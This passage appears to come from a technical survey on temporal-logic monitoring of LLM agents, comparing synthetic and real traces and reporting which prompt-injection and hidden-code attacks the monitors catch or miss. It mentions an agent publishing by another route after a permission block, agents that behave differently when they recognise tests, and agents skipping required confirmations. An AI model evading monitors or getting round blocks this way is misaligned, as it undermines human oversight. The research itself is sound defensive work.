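The hand-checked trace "a d" exposes this fault at once. A comparison between two copies of TRAC_R would not.

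### How well do language models audit logs?

Alamdari and colleagues tested whether a language model can find rule violations in a log by itself, without TRAC. They had several language-model agents carry out tasks in three simulated environments and follow a set of rules:

- In Trucks, a planning problem from a 2006 competition, the agent delivers 20 packages under 27 rules, such as "package 2 should be delivered before package 1".
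- In TextWorld, it cooks a meal under four rules. One is that it must examine every item in the step after taking it.
- In ScienceWorld, it measures temperatures under five rules. One is that it must measure a substance before putting it into a box.

The researchers compared four ways to audit the resulting logs. In the first, a model received the log and the rules in English and marked each action as compliant or not. In the second, it also received one to three examples for each rule. In the third, it also received the correct propositions for every step. In the fourth, the model only labelled the propositions, and TRAC_R checked the rules.

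TRAC_R with a language model as labeller had the highest F1 scores over 40 runs, and even small models used as labellers did better than the largest models judging alone. Giving the judges the correct propositions did not reliably improve their scores, which suggests that they struggled mainly to track the rules over time, not to recognise individual events.

The table shows how accurately each model labelled propositions:

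| Model | Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

Alamdari and colleagues call the models highly effective labellers, but that description fits Trucks less well than the other two environments. Every model got more than a fifth of the Trucks labels wrong. The smallest and largest models scored almost the same, so the errors probably come from something they share, such as unclear propositions or missing information in the prompt.

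Even a small error rate can matter in a long log. If errors were independent, a labeller with 98% accuracy would get 20 labels in a row right 67% of the time, and one with 78% accuracy less than 1% of the time. But many wrong labels don't change the verdict, because they concern propositions that no longer affect the rule.

The audit is also partly circular. The researchers took the correct answers from a run of TRAC_R with perfect labels, supplied by a program that reads the environment's state. They then scored TRAC_R with a language model as labeller, using the same formulas and algorithm. An error in either would appear in both runs, so only labelling errors could lower the score. The judges worked from the English rules and lost points wherever their reading differed from the formula, even if their reading was better.

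The reset could affect the results on Trucks, where seven of the 27 rules require one package to arrive before another, the same form as the running rule. If the researchers wrote these rules with weak until and ran the algorithm as published, the reference answers would contain false violations. TRAC_R would reproduce them, and a judge that correctly reported no violation would lose points. Running an independent evaluator or checking a few logs by hand would show whether this happened.

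### Why random events make a better test of temporal reasoning

The researchers also ran a controlled test on synthetic traces, which largely avoids this problem. Each step is a sentence about an animal, a shape, a colour and a number, such as a red oval with the number 19 next to a deer. The model reads the whole trace and answers whether it satisfies a rule. Half the traces do, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

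The random events remove two other explanations for a wrong answer. Labelling is trivial because the sentence names the colour and the animal. The model also can't guess from experience, because nothing makes a deer likely to follow a red oval. In a business log, a payment usually follows an invoice, so a model might answer "yes" without finding the payment.

The simple rule was that some event A happens and another event B happens later, or F(A ∧ X F B). The complex rule allowed 16 different sequences of events, all with the same last event. The researchers varied three things:

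| What varied | Trace length | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| gap between the events, 1 to 1,000 steps | grew with the gap | smaller models declined from a gap of about 10 to near guessing; frontier models stayed accurate | frontier models declined too; smaller models fell to guessing |
| number of rules, 1 to 20 | 500 steps (simple), 1,000 (complex) | accuracy fell, most clearly for smaller models | frontier models declined too |
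| number of propositions per step | about 100 steps | smaller models declined; frontier models stayed accurate | frontier models declined too |

In the test with several rules, each rule had an independent 50% chance of being satisfied, and the model had to give a verdict on each. To add propositions, the researchers described several numbered entities in every step, each with its own animal, shape, colour and number. The rule concerned specific entities, and the others were distractions.

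They also tried seven kinds of rule in three wordings: informal English, precise English, and precise English with the formula. No wording reliably improved accuracy, so vague language probably wasn't the main cause of the errors. They didn't run TRAC on these traces, because it would make no mistakes on such rules if the labels were correct.

The first test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the distance between the two events. A larger distance also meant a longer trace, so a model may have failed because it had to search more text. A cleaner design would keep every trace the same length, such as 1,000 steps, and move only the two events.

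The experiments used GPT-4o mini and the six models in the labelling table. All seven date from 2024 or 2025, and current models are much stronger, so the gaps and rule counts at which accuracy falls are probably out of date. The models also had no external tools. A model that can run code could write a small monitor for the rule, which would divide the work much as TRAC does.

### Testing a monitor that blocks calls

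A fixed trace is enough to test a monitor that only reports, but a monitor that can block calls changes what happens next. Suppose the agent attempts "o d a d" in an environment with one file, and the monitor blocks the first deletion. The file still exists, so once the user approves, the second deletion is legitimate. But the automaton for the running rule entered its "violated" state at the first attempt and stays there, so a monitor that blocks in that state will also block the approved deletion.

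Ferrando distinguishes attempts from completed effects. If the rule is about effects, the labelling function must not count a blocked deletion as a deletion.

Ferrando tested a temporal monitor and a second monitor that inspected reports, using scripted agents whose actions were fixed in advance. The scripts contained 34 tool calls, six of them unsafe, and a ledger recorded which calls took effect. The labels came from the scripts rather than the monitors' verdicts, so the test was not circular. All six unsafe calls went through with no monitor, two went through with either monitor alone, and none went through with both. No configuration blocked a safe call, including the legitimate calls that some scripts made after a blocked one.

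Another test included approvals for several incidents. When Ferrando removed the incident's identity from the events, the monitor accepted an approval for one incident as permission to report on another. Traces that each contained only one incident could not have revealed this.

Guards that rely on a language model to enforce the order of an agent's actions can fail in simple cases. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the guardrail model DynaGuard on a shop's customer-service agent. The policy required the agent to confirm the user's identity before doing anything else, but it looked up an order and disclosed the details without confirming it. Across all their benchmarks, agents based on open-weight models conformed to the policies in 38% of cases without a guardrail, 74% with DynaGuard, and 100% with the researchers' own system,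 which checks each call against a formula. That system blocks every call its formulas forbid, so its result depends on whether the formulas capture the policy.

Alamdari and colleagues also extended TRAC to intervene before a violation happens. It samples possible next actions and estimates the risk that the agent will break a rule within three steps. If the risk is too high, it picks the best of five sampled actions, adds a warning to the prompt, or switches to a copy of the model whose only instruction is to follow the rules. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these three methods lowered the violation rate, and task performance stayed about the same. This is weak evidence for any single combination, because if none of the methods had any effect, at least one would still beat the baseline by chance about three times in four. The researchers again counted violations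 with TRAC_R and perfect labels, so any mistake in the formulas would affect both the interventions and their measured results.

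## What do the logs of real agents contain and lack?

A generated trace already consists of letters, but a real agent leaves a log of messages, tool calls and results that someone has to convert into letters. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a benchmark for faults in how coding agents work, defines this conversion as a deterministic mapping from a raw log to an ordered sequence of standard events. The same log therefore always gives the same trace, but that trace may still be wrong.

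### How a log becomes a trace

A simple converter puts the agent's tool calls in order and applies the labelling function to each. Both steps can go wrong.

The order of actions can be unclear because agents often do several things at once. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLogs*, collected 635,886 sessions of coding agents on GitHub, where a single log entry can contain several tool calls. Similarly, Li, Li and Cheng (2026), in *Canonical Procedural Actions*, annotate customer-service logs in which one message may both present the available products and ask the customer to authorise a change. They give both actions the same position and assume no order between them, so a rule about which came first can't be checked there.

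It can also be unclear how often an action happened. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an agent sends the same payment instruction twice. The transcript may show two messages and two responses whether the tool paid twice or paid once and left two records. A logged action may also not have happened at all. *GH-AWTrace* (2026), a dataset of agent runs on GitHub, includes a run in which a permission rule blocks the agent's command to publish a summary, and the agent then publishes it another way. A converter that counted every call as an effect would record two publications instead of one.

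One call can also make several propositions true at once. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* that these propositions must share one step in the trace. Suppose a rule requires an approval within the last three steps, and the user approved a deletion two calls ago. If each call makes two propositions true and the converter gives each its own step, the approval is four steps back and the monitor raises a false alarm, with nothing in the output to reveal the mistake.

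### Five rules on three collections of runs

Kekatos and colleagues tested in October 2026 how well temporal rules work on logs that other researchers had already published. They replayed the logs through the monitor MonPoly without running any agent. Their five general rules all have the form of the running rule, G(d → O a), "every risky action has an approval at some earlier point". In place of deletion, d stands for one of five kinds of action:

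- destroying something, such as deleting a file or cancelling a booking;
- removing a protection, such as unlocking a door;
- paying or transferring money;
- sending or sharing data with others;
- changing a setting or operating a device.

Most of the logs come from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads. The main analysis uses GPT-4o's runs, 6,680 with an attack and 123 without. The attack succeeded in 1,931 of the attacked runs. The second collection, *STAC* (2025), has 483 chains of calls that look harmless individually but do damage together. These logs are partly constructed, because Li, He and colleagues had a language model plan the chains, tested them in the environment and wrote synthetic earlier turns around them. The third, R-Judge, has 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe.

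These labels record whether harm occurred, not whether a run satisfies a formula. The results therefore measure how well the rules detect harm, and a monitor that evaluates every formula correctly can still score badly. The researchers report the share of harmful runs with an alarm, which corresponds to recall, and the share of benign runs with an alarm.

| Collection | Harmful runs with an alarm | Benign runs with an alarm |
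|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 chains, at the final harmful step (71.8%) | the collection has none |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

AgentDojo has only 123 benign runs, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%. The detection rate is lowest on R-Judge because most of its unsafe records involve harmful text, such as bad advice or a privacy leak, which a rule about the order of actions can't detect.

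In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful call, usually just one call earlier. In another 17.7%, it came at that call, early enough for a monitor that checks calls before they run to block it. But a replay can't show what the agent would have done after being blocked.

### Why four monitors agreed on 347 alarms

The researchers first found the 347 STAC alarms with their own reference monitor. They then ran the same rules on MonPoly, its formally verified version VeriMon, and DejaVu, which uses a different algorithm. All three monitors raised the same 347 alarms.

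This agreement makes a programming error in the monitors unlikely, but it can't rule out a labelling mistake, since all four read the same converted log. The log was also an easy test of temporal reasoning, because 347 of its 357 steps violate a rule. A program that raised an alarm at every step would have differed from the monitors at only ten steps.

### Why the rules raise so many false alarms

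None of the AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so O a is never true and G(d → O a) becomes G ¬d, "never do anything risky". The vacuity test produces the same formula when it replaces a with "false". A list of forbidden action types would have given the same verdicts as the temporal logic.

Such a list works badly wherever the agent's job involves risky actions. The results for the four groups of AgentDojo tasks show this clearly:

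| Tasks | Successful attacks with an alarm | Benign runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

A banking agent has to move money whether or not someone is attacking it, so almost every run triggers an alarm. Travel tasks involve few payments or messages, so the rules miss most attacks and raise few false alarms.

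In the 36 benign runs, the agent did something risky without prior approval, so the monitor's alarms were technically correct. They count as false because the user had presumably asked for the action in the opening message. Treating that message as an approval would remove every false alarm, but also every correct one, because these rules let one approval cover the rest of the run.

STAC and R-Judge also contain few approvals. The researchers searched the tool names and found an approval in 6 of the 483 STAC chains and 2 of the 571 R-Judge records. Even these may not record a person's approval. In the STAC chain that became "o o a d" in the running example, the agent itself made the "approval" call, and nothing in the chain shows that a person agreed.

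None of the three collections has timestamps, so a monitor can check that an approval came before a deletion, but not how long before. The logs also lack structured records of how each action changed the environment.

### Where approvals do occur

AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals because each run has exactly one user message, which sets the task. The agent then works alone, and the user never gets a chance to approve anything it proposes, so even a better converter could not find an approval.

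Each STAC chain has several user messages, which the researchers also searched. A strict search found words of permission in 39 chains, but those words came before the harmful step in only 3.

For comparison, the researchers searched 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves airline or retail customers and a language model plays the customer. The benchmark's policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing anything, such as a booking.

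| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs searched | 6,899 | 483 | 1,980 |
| User messages per run, on average | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Permission before the harmful step or change | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

In all 1,039 τ-bench runs with permission, the customer was replying to an agent message with no tool call, so the customer was probably confirming a proposal. The share of runs with permission was between 46% and 65% for both types of customer and both models tested. Logs can therefore contain approvals if the user has a chance to give them.

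About 89% of the τ-bench runs contain a change, and roughly four in ten of those have no recognisable permission before the change. In some of these the agent may have broken the policy, and in others the customer may have agreed in words the search missed. A tester would have to read the runs to tell which. τ-bench also has no attack labels, so testers can't use it to measure how many attacks the rules would detect once approvals are present.

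Even a reader may find it hard to identify an approval. The annotation scheme by Li, Li and Cheng uses the same label for messages that ask a customer to authorise a change and messages that ask the customer to specify it. A customer who answers "the blue one" has specified a product but may not have authorised an exchange. On a scale from 0 to 1, two language-model annotators had an overlap of 0.98 on which actions each message contained. The overlap fell to 0.80 when they also had to cite the same supporting events. Both figures measure the annotators' consistency, not whether the labels are correct.

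### How accurate is labelling by tool name?

Kekatos and colleagues classify each call's action by keywords in the tool's name. To check this method, they labelled 54 tool names by hand without looking at the detection results. The keyword method exactly matched the hand labels for 47 names (87%), with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.84. It was worst at finding tools that send data out, missing two of six.

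More accurate labels didn't make the rules more useful. Replacing the keyword labels with hand labels raised detection on AgentDojo from 70.1% to 79.9%, but also raised false alarms from 29.3% to 43.9%. Without approvals, a rule raises an alarm at every call labelled as risky, so labelling more of the risky calls increases both figures.

Mistaking other calls for approvals does more damage, because each false approval silences every later alarm in its run. The faulty keyword "ack" made the monitor count 595 calls to two Slack tools as approvals. AgentDojo contains no real approvals, so every approval the monitor registered there was wrong. Fixing this raised detection on the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%. The researchers had also misclassified tools that only list past transactions as payment tools. They corrected both errors after seeing results, which can bias a study, but they report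 the figures from before and after.

Elkoussy and Perez avoid keywords by writing their rules for particular tools and their arguments. This removes the guesswork, but the rules must be rewritten for each new set of tools.

### Rules about who receives the money

A rule can be more precise if it uses information that the logs contain. AgentDojo's banking logs often show who receives a transfer and whom the user has dealt with before. Kekatos and colleagues therefore replaced the general rule for payments with "no transfer to a payee who hasn't appeared in the earlier account records". Their similar rule for emails allows only recipients who have already appeared in records such as the address book or calendar.

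| Rule, tested on GPT-4o | Successful attacks with an alarm | Benign runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| any payment needs an approval | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| no payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| any message or export needs an approval | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| no email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

The payee rule removed almost half of the false alarms on banking tasks but lost about an eighth of the detections. The recipient rule removed over a quarter of the false alarms on office tasks but lost about a twelfth of the detections. Whether an action such as a transfer is allowed under these rules depends on what happened earlier in the run.

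The benign samples are small, so the researchers also pooled the runs of all the models. The payee rule removed alarms from 75 of 700 benign banking runs, the recipient rule removed them from 37 of 1,376 benign office runs, and neither rule added any. The researchers report this difference as highly significant, but the size of the reduction is more informative than the significance test, because the new rules only add a condition to the old ones and so could never have added an alarm.

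False alarms across all AgentDojo tasks fell from 29.0% to 24.2% of benign runs with both new rules in the full set of five, while detection barely changed. Many benign runs still triggered one of the other rules. The payee rule also raises a false alarm whenever a user wants to pay someone for the first time, and only an approval in the log could show that the payment is legitimate.

### Newer models and deployed agents

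The replayed runs come mostly from older models. The GPT-4o version in the main analysis dates from May 2024, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *AgentDojo* page lists 29 tested configurations, nearly all with models from 2024 or early 2025. Detection and false-alarm rates depend heavily on the model. Across the 22 models that Kekatos and colleagues compared, detection ranged from 48% to 92% and false alarms from 17% to 35%. Current models may behave differently, but their logs would still lack approvals if the benchmark gives the user no opportunity to approve.

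Some newer logs record real work, mainly by coding agents. Richards and colleagues collected sessions dating from May 2025 to September 2026, with 28 million tool calls in total. The agent works alone within each session, much as in AgentDojo, so a developer can normally respond only between sessions. The records often lack the text that triggered the session, which makes it hard to judge what the developer had authorised. *SWE-chat* (2026) has almost 18,000 sessions with about 13 user messages each, so it may include approvals. The developers who used the agents chose to publish their sessions, and may not be typical users.

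Some deployed agents record approvals and timestamps already. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, describes an event for every permission decision, with the time, the session, the tool and the source of the decision. These logs need careful conversion too:

- **Accepted calls:** A call can run only after an "accept", so a labelling function that treats every "accept" as an approval makes the running rule impossible to violate. Some of these decisions come from a user who clicked "Yes". Those with the source "config" usually come from a setting or an earlier choice, without a new question to the user, and the event doesn't show which.
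- **Rejected calls:** A rejected call leaves a decision but no result. A converter that reads decisions finds attempts, and one that reads results finds calls that ran.
- **Order:** When a user resumes a session, the event numbers can repeat or go down. The converter should sort by timestamp first.
- **Arguments:** The log omits the details of a tool call by default. Even with details switched on, it cuts off long values, so a file name may be incomplete.

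Permission records like these are still uncommon in research. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems usually record inputs and outputs, but less often the permissions behind an action. It also warns that logs in the same format can mean different things, as the different kinds of "accept" illustrate.

### Twelve fields for every event

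Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for every event. For a deletion in the running example, they might look like this:

| Field | Example | What a monitor could check |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | 14:05:20 | whether the approval is recent enough |
| actor | the agent | who approved and who acted |
| tool | delete_file | which tool the agent used |
| action | delete | the kind of action, without keywords |
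| object | report.docx | whether the approval was for this file |
| recipient | none | who receives a payment or message |
| source | the user's request | where the file name came from |
| approval_id | 17 | which approval permits the deletion |
| session_id | 4 | whether the approval belongs to this session |
| state_before | file exists | whether the deletion was possible |
| state_after | file gone | whether the deletion took effect |
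| trust_domain | file system | whether the entry comes from a trusted source |

A monitor needs the trust domain because log content can be manipulated. The three replayed collections record the tool and action, and in some runs the object or recipient, but have no timestamps, approval identifiers, session identifiers, states or trust domains. Deployed agents log more of what a monitor needs. Anthropic's documentation for Cowork, a desktop assistant, lists timestamps, sessions, tools, arguments and permission decisions, but no states before and after an action and no trust domain.

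The twelve fields don't include an identifier for each event, which would help distinguish a repeated payment from a single payment logged twice. The event format in *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), a benchmark for tracing failures to their origin, includes one, along with links from each event to those it depends on. It also stores the correct labels separately from the events. A generator should do the same, so that a monitor can't read the labels from the log.

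A generator that fills in these fields has to keep them consistent. Timestamps must not go backwards, an approval identifier must refer to an earlier approval, and each action must start from the state the previous one left. The environment model can supply the states. The generator also needs a simulated user who can reply after the agent proposes an action, or the approval field will stay empty.

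The extra fields allow much more precise tests. Four different runs are all "a d" when written as letters: the user approved this file, the user approved a different file, the approval is two days old, or the agent approved its own request. A generator can start with the first run and change one field at a time to produce the others. If the rule requires a recent approval from the user for the same file, only the first run satisfies it. A monitor that ignores one of these fields will then give the wrong verdict on exactly one of the four runs.

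Kekatos and colleagues generated synthetic traces because the published logs couldn't test their rules about time. One rule allows an agent to send data out only if the user consented within the last 24 hours. They generated 1,400 traces, 200 for each of seven rules. About half violated the rule, and some fell just inside or outside a time limit. MonPoly gave the correct verdict on all of them. It also passed 780 checks on altered traces. For example, the researchers added an irrelevant event, which must not change the verdict, or moved a consent past its time limit. They wrote the traces for the same rules MonPoly was checking, so the perfect score shows that it handles time limits and variables correctly, not that the rules would catch attacks on a real agent.

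## Do results on synthetic traces carry over to real agents?

A monitor can pass every synthetic test and still do badly on a real agent. To rule this out, a tester has to check whether real agents produce traces like the synthetic ones, whether the labels hold when an agent acts in the real environment, and whether a monitor's score on synthetic traces predicts its score on real ones. These questions need separate tests. For example, replaying the synthetic traces may confirm every label even if no real agent ever commits the violations in them.

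### Do real agents produce such traces?

The tester records runs of a real agent, converts the logs with the monitor's labelling function, and compares the resulting traces with the generated ones. The most useful features to compare are trace length, the position of the first violation, and the share of satisfying traces in which the specification holds only vacuously.

In the running example with one file, 15 executable four-step traces break the rule "no deletion before an approval": 8 at step 1, 4 at step 2, 2 at step 3 and 1 at step 4. Suppose a real agent's logs contain 40 violations, ten at each step. If the generator drew 40 violations uniformly from those 15 traces, about 21 would be at step 1, 11 at step 2, 5 at step 3 and 3 at step 4. Fewer than one in 4,000 such samples would have ten or more at step 4, so the agent's violations tend to come later than the generator's.

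Trace lengths vary a lot even between published collections. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 24 steps for its own benchmark, 9 for ATBench and 5.4 for R-Judge. A monitor that loses track of approvals after ten steps would have few chances to fail on R-Judge.

Another test is whether a classifier can tell generated runs from recorded ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI replays past user conversations with a new model before its release. For coding agents, a second language model simulates the tools' responses. According to *The Core Methodology*, a web summary of the study, a classifier distinguished simulated runs from real ones with 49.5% accuracy, about the same as guessing. *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of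 the simulated traffic as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and nearly 100% of traditional tests. This matters because an agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

OpenAI also used the simulations to forecast how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur after release. For kinds whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were right about the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately challenging prompts. The results were more mixed across all kinds. These simulations have the advantage of starting from real conversations, which a generator working from a formula doesn't do.

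### Violations by simulated and physical robots

Peng and colleagues, who generated the safe robot demonstrations described earlier, also compared simulated runs with runs on a physical robot arm. They tested their three strongest control models on one Clutter task and the first half of one Cabinet task, stopping once the drawer was open and its path was clear. For each task, they set up one physical scene to match the simulated one. Both in simulation and on the arm, each model did 30 runs per task in the original scene and 30 in changed scenes, 15 with a different-looking target object and 15 with the objects moved. This gave 360 simulated and 360 physical runs across 12 combinations of model, task and setting.

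The table shows how many of the 30 runs in each combination broke a safety rule.

| Task and scene | Model | Simulated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, original | π0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| | π0 | 0 | 0 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 0 | 4 |
| Clutter, changed | π0.5 | 0 | 17 |
| | π0 | 0 | 20 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 0 | 16 |
| Cabinet, original | π0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| | π0 | 9 | 4 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 12 | 21 |
| Cabinet, changed | π0.5 | 4 | 19 |
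| | π0 | 6 | 14 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 9 | 4 |

The simulation predicted safe task completion well. It ranked the three models in the same order as the physical runs in all four settings, and the simulated and physical rates of safe completion had a correlation of 0.88 across the 12 combinations of model and setting. The correlation was 0.91 for task completion regardless of safety, but only 0.09 for violations, which is practically no relationship. In the changed Cabinet scenes, the simulation reversed the models' order on violations.

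The Clutter results are the most worrying for a tester. None of the 180 simulated runs broke a rule, but 57 of the 180 physical runs did. A test set built from the simulated runs would contain no examples of violations that the physical robot often commits.

Part of this gap may come from how the runs were labelled. In simulation a monitor applied exact thresholds to the objects' positions, while on the physical robot an operator judged each run by eye. Peng and colleagues also note that the scenes matched only approximately. If the operator also scored recordings of the simulated runs, comparing those scores with the monitor's verdicts would show how much the labelling method contributes. The monitor never ran on the physical robot, so the study doesn't measure how accurate it would be there.

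### Do the labels hold in the real environment?

A tester can check the generator's labels by replaying synthetic traces with the real tools, labeling each replay under the same rule, and counting how often the two labels differ. For at least a random sample, a person should label the replay without seeing the generator's label. If 4 of 200 sampled labels are wrong, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8% to 5%.

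For many collections of synthetic traces, no one has checked whether results carry over to real agents. *JANUS* (2026) simulates risky agent runs without executing any real tools, then discards those that don't match the intended pattern of risk. This produces harmful runs safely, but the harm exists only in tool outputs written by a model.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present RAS-Eval in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling*. The framework lets each agent act in an isolated container and records every tool call and every returned result as a separate event. It also inspects the environment throughout the run to observe the effects, but checks only facts that a rule mentions, such as whether a certain file exists. This keeps the overhead of observation low.

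A program then works out which atomic propositions are true at each event and passes only these truth values to nuXmv, a model checker. Suppose the agent gets approval and then deletes a file. The run has four events: the approval call, its result, the delete call and its result. RAS-Eval adds a starting state at time 0 and a final state at time 5 that repeats forever. The proposition "the file exists" is true from time 0 to 3 and false from time 4 on. nuXmv checks the rule on this single path in about 0.3 seconds.

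Because the propositions can describe the environment, the running rule can be written as "the file exists" W "the user has approved". This version also catches a script that removes the file without calling the delete tool.

Rules with "next" need care here because a call and its result take up two steps, so "in the next step" no longer means "in the next call". The repeating final state also gives every event a successor, so next and weak next mean the same thing, as they did in *SENTINEL*'s equivalence check.

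Fu and colleagues built 200 ordinary tasks and 800 attacks, and ran them with eight models in eight harnesses, the programs that carry out a model's tool calls. Two of the four attack types place malicious instructions in a tool's output or description, which the agent reads. The other two hide malicious code in a skill package (a downloadable set of instructions and scripts) or inside a tool. They also checked the same runs again with less evidence, to find out whether observing the environment mattered. The table shows the share of attacks that each check counted as successful.

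| Evidence | Tool output | Tool description | Code in a skill | Code in a tool | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| environment throughout the run | 90.0% | 90.5% | 94.5% | 100% | 93.8% |
| environment at the end only | 89.5% | 89.5% | 20.0% | 96.5% | 73.9% |
| calls and results only | 90.0% | 91.0% | 7.0% | 0% | 47.0% |

When an attack works through text, the agent itself makes the harmful call, so the log is nearly enough to label the trace. Code hidden in a tool leaves almost nothing in the log, and a labeller with only the calls and results would have marked all 200 successful attacks of this kind as safe. The final state isn't enough either, because a later step can remove a forbidden directory that a script created. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the totals. For attacks through tool output, the success rate fell by only half a percentage point when the checker used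 just the final state, but 8.5% of the individual verdicts changed.

This affects generated collections too. *AgentDoG* accepts an unsafe trajectory only if the compromise can be observed in the steps after the risk appears. This filter makes the labels easier to defend, but it excludes cases like the hidden code.

The rules in RAS-Eval can be wrong as well, because a language model wrote them. After spot checks, Fu and colleagues revised 128 of the 956 rules about task completion, mostly because the rules were too strict. They also had the same system write rules for AgentDojo and compared the results with those of AgentDojo's own checking programs. The results matched in 95.2% of cases for security and 84.5% for task completion. Some disagreements arose because AgentDojo requires particular words in the final answer, and others because a generated rule allowed only one way of doing the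 task.

Having a language model label the recorded runs would be cheaper, but its labels can depend on how a run is written up. Fu and colleagues added a sentence claiming that the run had been secure, or insecure, shortened the log, or removed the agent's reasoning. At least one of these changes reversed a language-model judge's security verdict in 25% of runs, and in 41% for a judge that could inspect the restored environment. The formal check's verdicts didn't change because it doesn't use that text.

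RAS-Eval's attack rates don't estimate how often agents cause harm in deployment, because a program refined each attack for up to 18 attempts and kept the most effective versions. The banks and hotels were also local imitations, although some tools, such as web search, used real services.

### Reweighting the recall

Even if every label is right, recall on a synthetic set depends on the mix of violations in it. The tester can correct for this by measuring recall separately for each type of violation and weighting it by how common that type is in real runs:

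overall recall = Σ pᵥ rᵥ

Here pᵥ is the share of real violations that are of type v, and rᵥ is the monitor's recall on that type. Suppose a monitor for the running rule stops checking after three calls. It catches every violation at steps 1 to 3 and none at step 4.

| First violation at | Recall | Share in the synthetic set | Share if real violations are evenly spread | Share if all are at the last step |
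|---|---|---|---|---|
| step 1 | 100% | 8/15 | 1/4 | 0 |
| step 2 | 100% | 4/15 | 1/4 | 0 |
| step 3 | 100% | 2/15 | 1/4 | 0 |
| step 4 | 0% | 1/15 | 1/4 | 1 |
| **overall recall** | | **93%** | **75%** | **0%** |

The monitor is the same in all three cases. An agent that always reads three files before deleting one would get past it every time.

The real shares are usually uncertain because they come from few recorded violations. If 10 of 40 real violations were at step 4, the 95% interval for their share would be 14% to 40%, and the monitor's overall recall could be between 60% and 86%.

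The formula also assumes that the monitor detects synthetic and real violations of the same type equally well. That can fail if the types are too broad. For example, "deletion at step 2" may cover both an ordinary call and a script with hidden code, and a monitor that reads only calls will miss the script. If the generator never produces some type, the tester can only give a range for overall recall. If that type makes up 20% of real violations and recall on the rest is 93%, overall recall is between about 74% and 94%.

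The same calculation works for false alarms if we replace types of violations with types of satisfying traces. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever a session ends without an approval may raise few false alarms on a test set full of approved deletions, but many in an office where most sessions delete nothing.

### Few studies score the same monitors on both kinds of trace

The direct test is to score several monitors on synthetic and real traces under the same rules and compare the scores and rankings. Very few studies come close. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) mapped 262 papers on validating agents and found only 14 mainly about whether behaviour stays acceptable over time. It didn't count comparisons of synthetic and real traces, but those can hardly be more common. One reason such comparisons are rare is that real trajectories are often expensive, sensitive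 or unsafe to collect, as Li and colleagues point out. Alamdari and colleagues tested language models on both agent logs and synthetic traces, but with different rules, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

Wang and colleagues come closest to testing this. Their benchmark covers harm that agents cause without any attacker, for example by skipping a confirmation before a transfer. It has 536 synthetic runs, 400 of them unsafe, and another 60 runs, 30 of them unsafe, reconstructed from problems and normal behaviour found in audits of a company's office agents. The same language models and guard models judged both sets. The table gives their recall and false-alarm rates, calculated from the published scores. Two other guard models found almost no unsafe runs in either set.

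| Model | Recall, synthetic | Recall, reconstructed | False alarms, synthetic | False alarms, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 87% | 40% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86% | 97% | 32% | 43% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 83% | 93% | 15% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 87% | 24% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89% | 93% | 53% | 57% |
| GLM-5 | 79% | 90% | 14% | 57% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
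| ShieldAgent | 81% | 90% | 74% | 33% |
| AgentDoG-Llama-8B | 92% | 80% | 86% | 50% |
| AgentDoG-Qwen-7B | 96% | 57% | 93% | 43% |

For the seven general-purpose models at the top, recall on synthetic runs carried over fairly well to reconstructed runs, but false-alarm rates mostly did not. MiniMax-M2.5 raised the fewest false alarms of the seven on synthetic runs and the most on reconstructed ones. There were only 30 safe reconstructed runs, so its true false-alarm rate on such runs could be anywhere from 56% to 86%, but even 56% is far above 10%.

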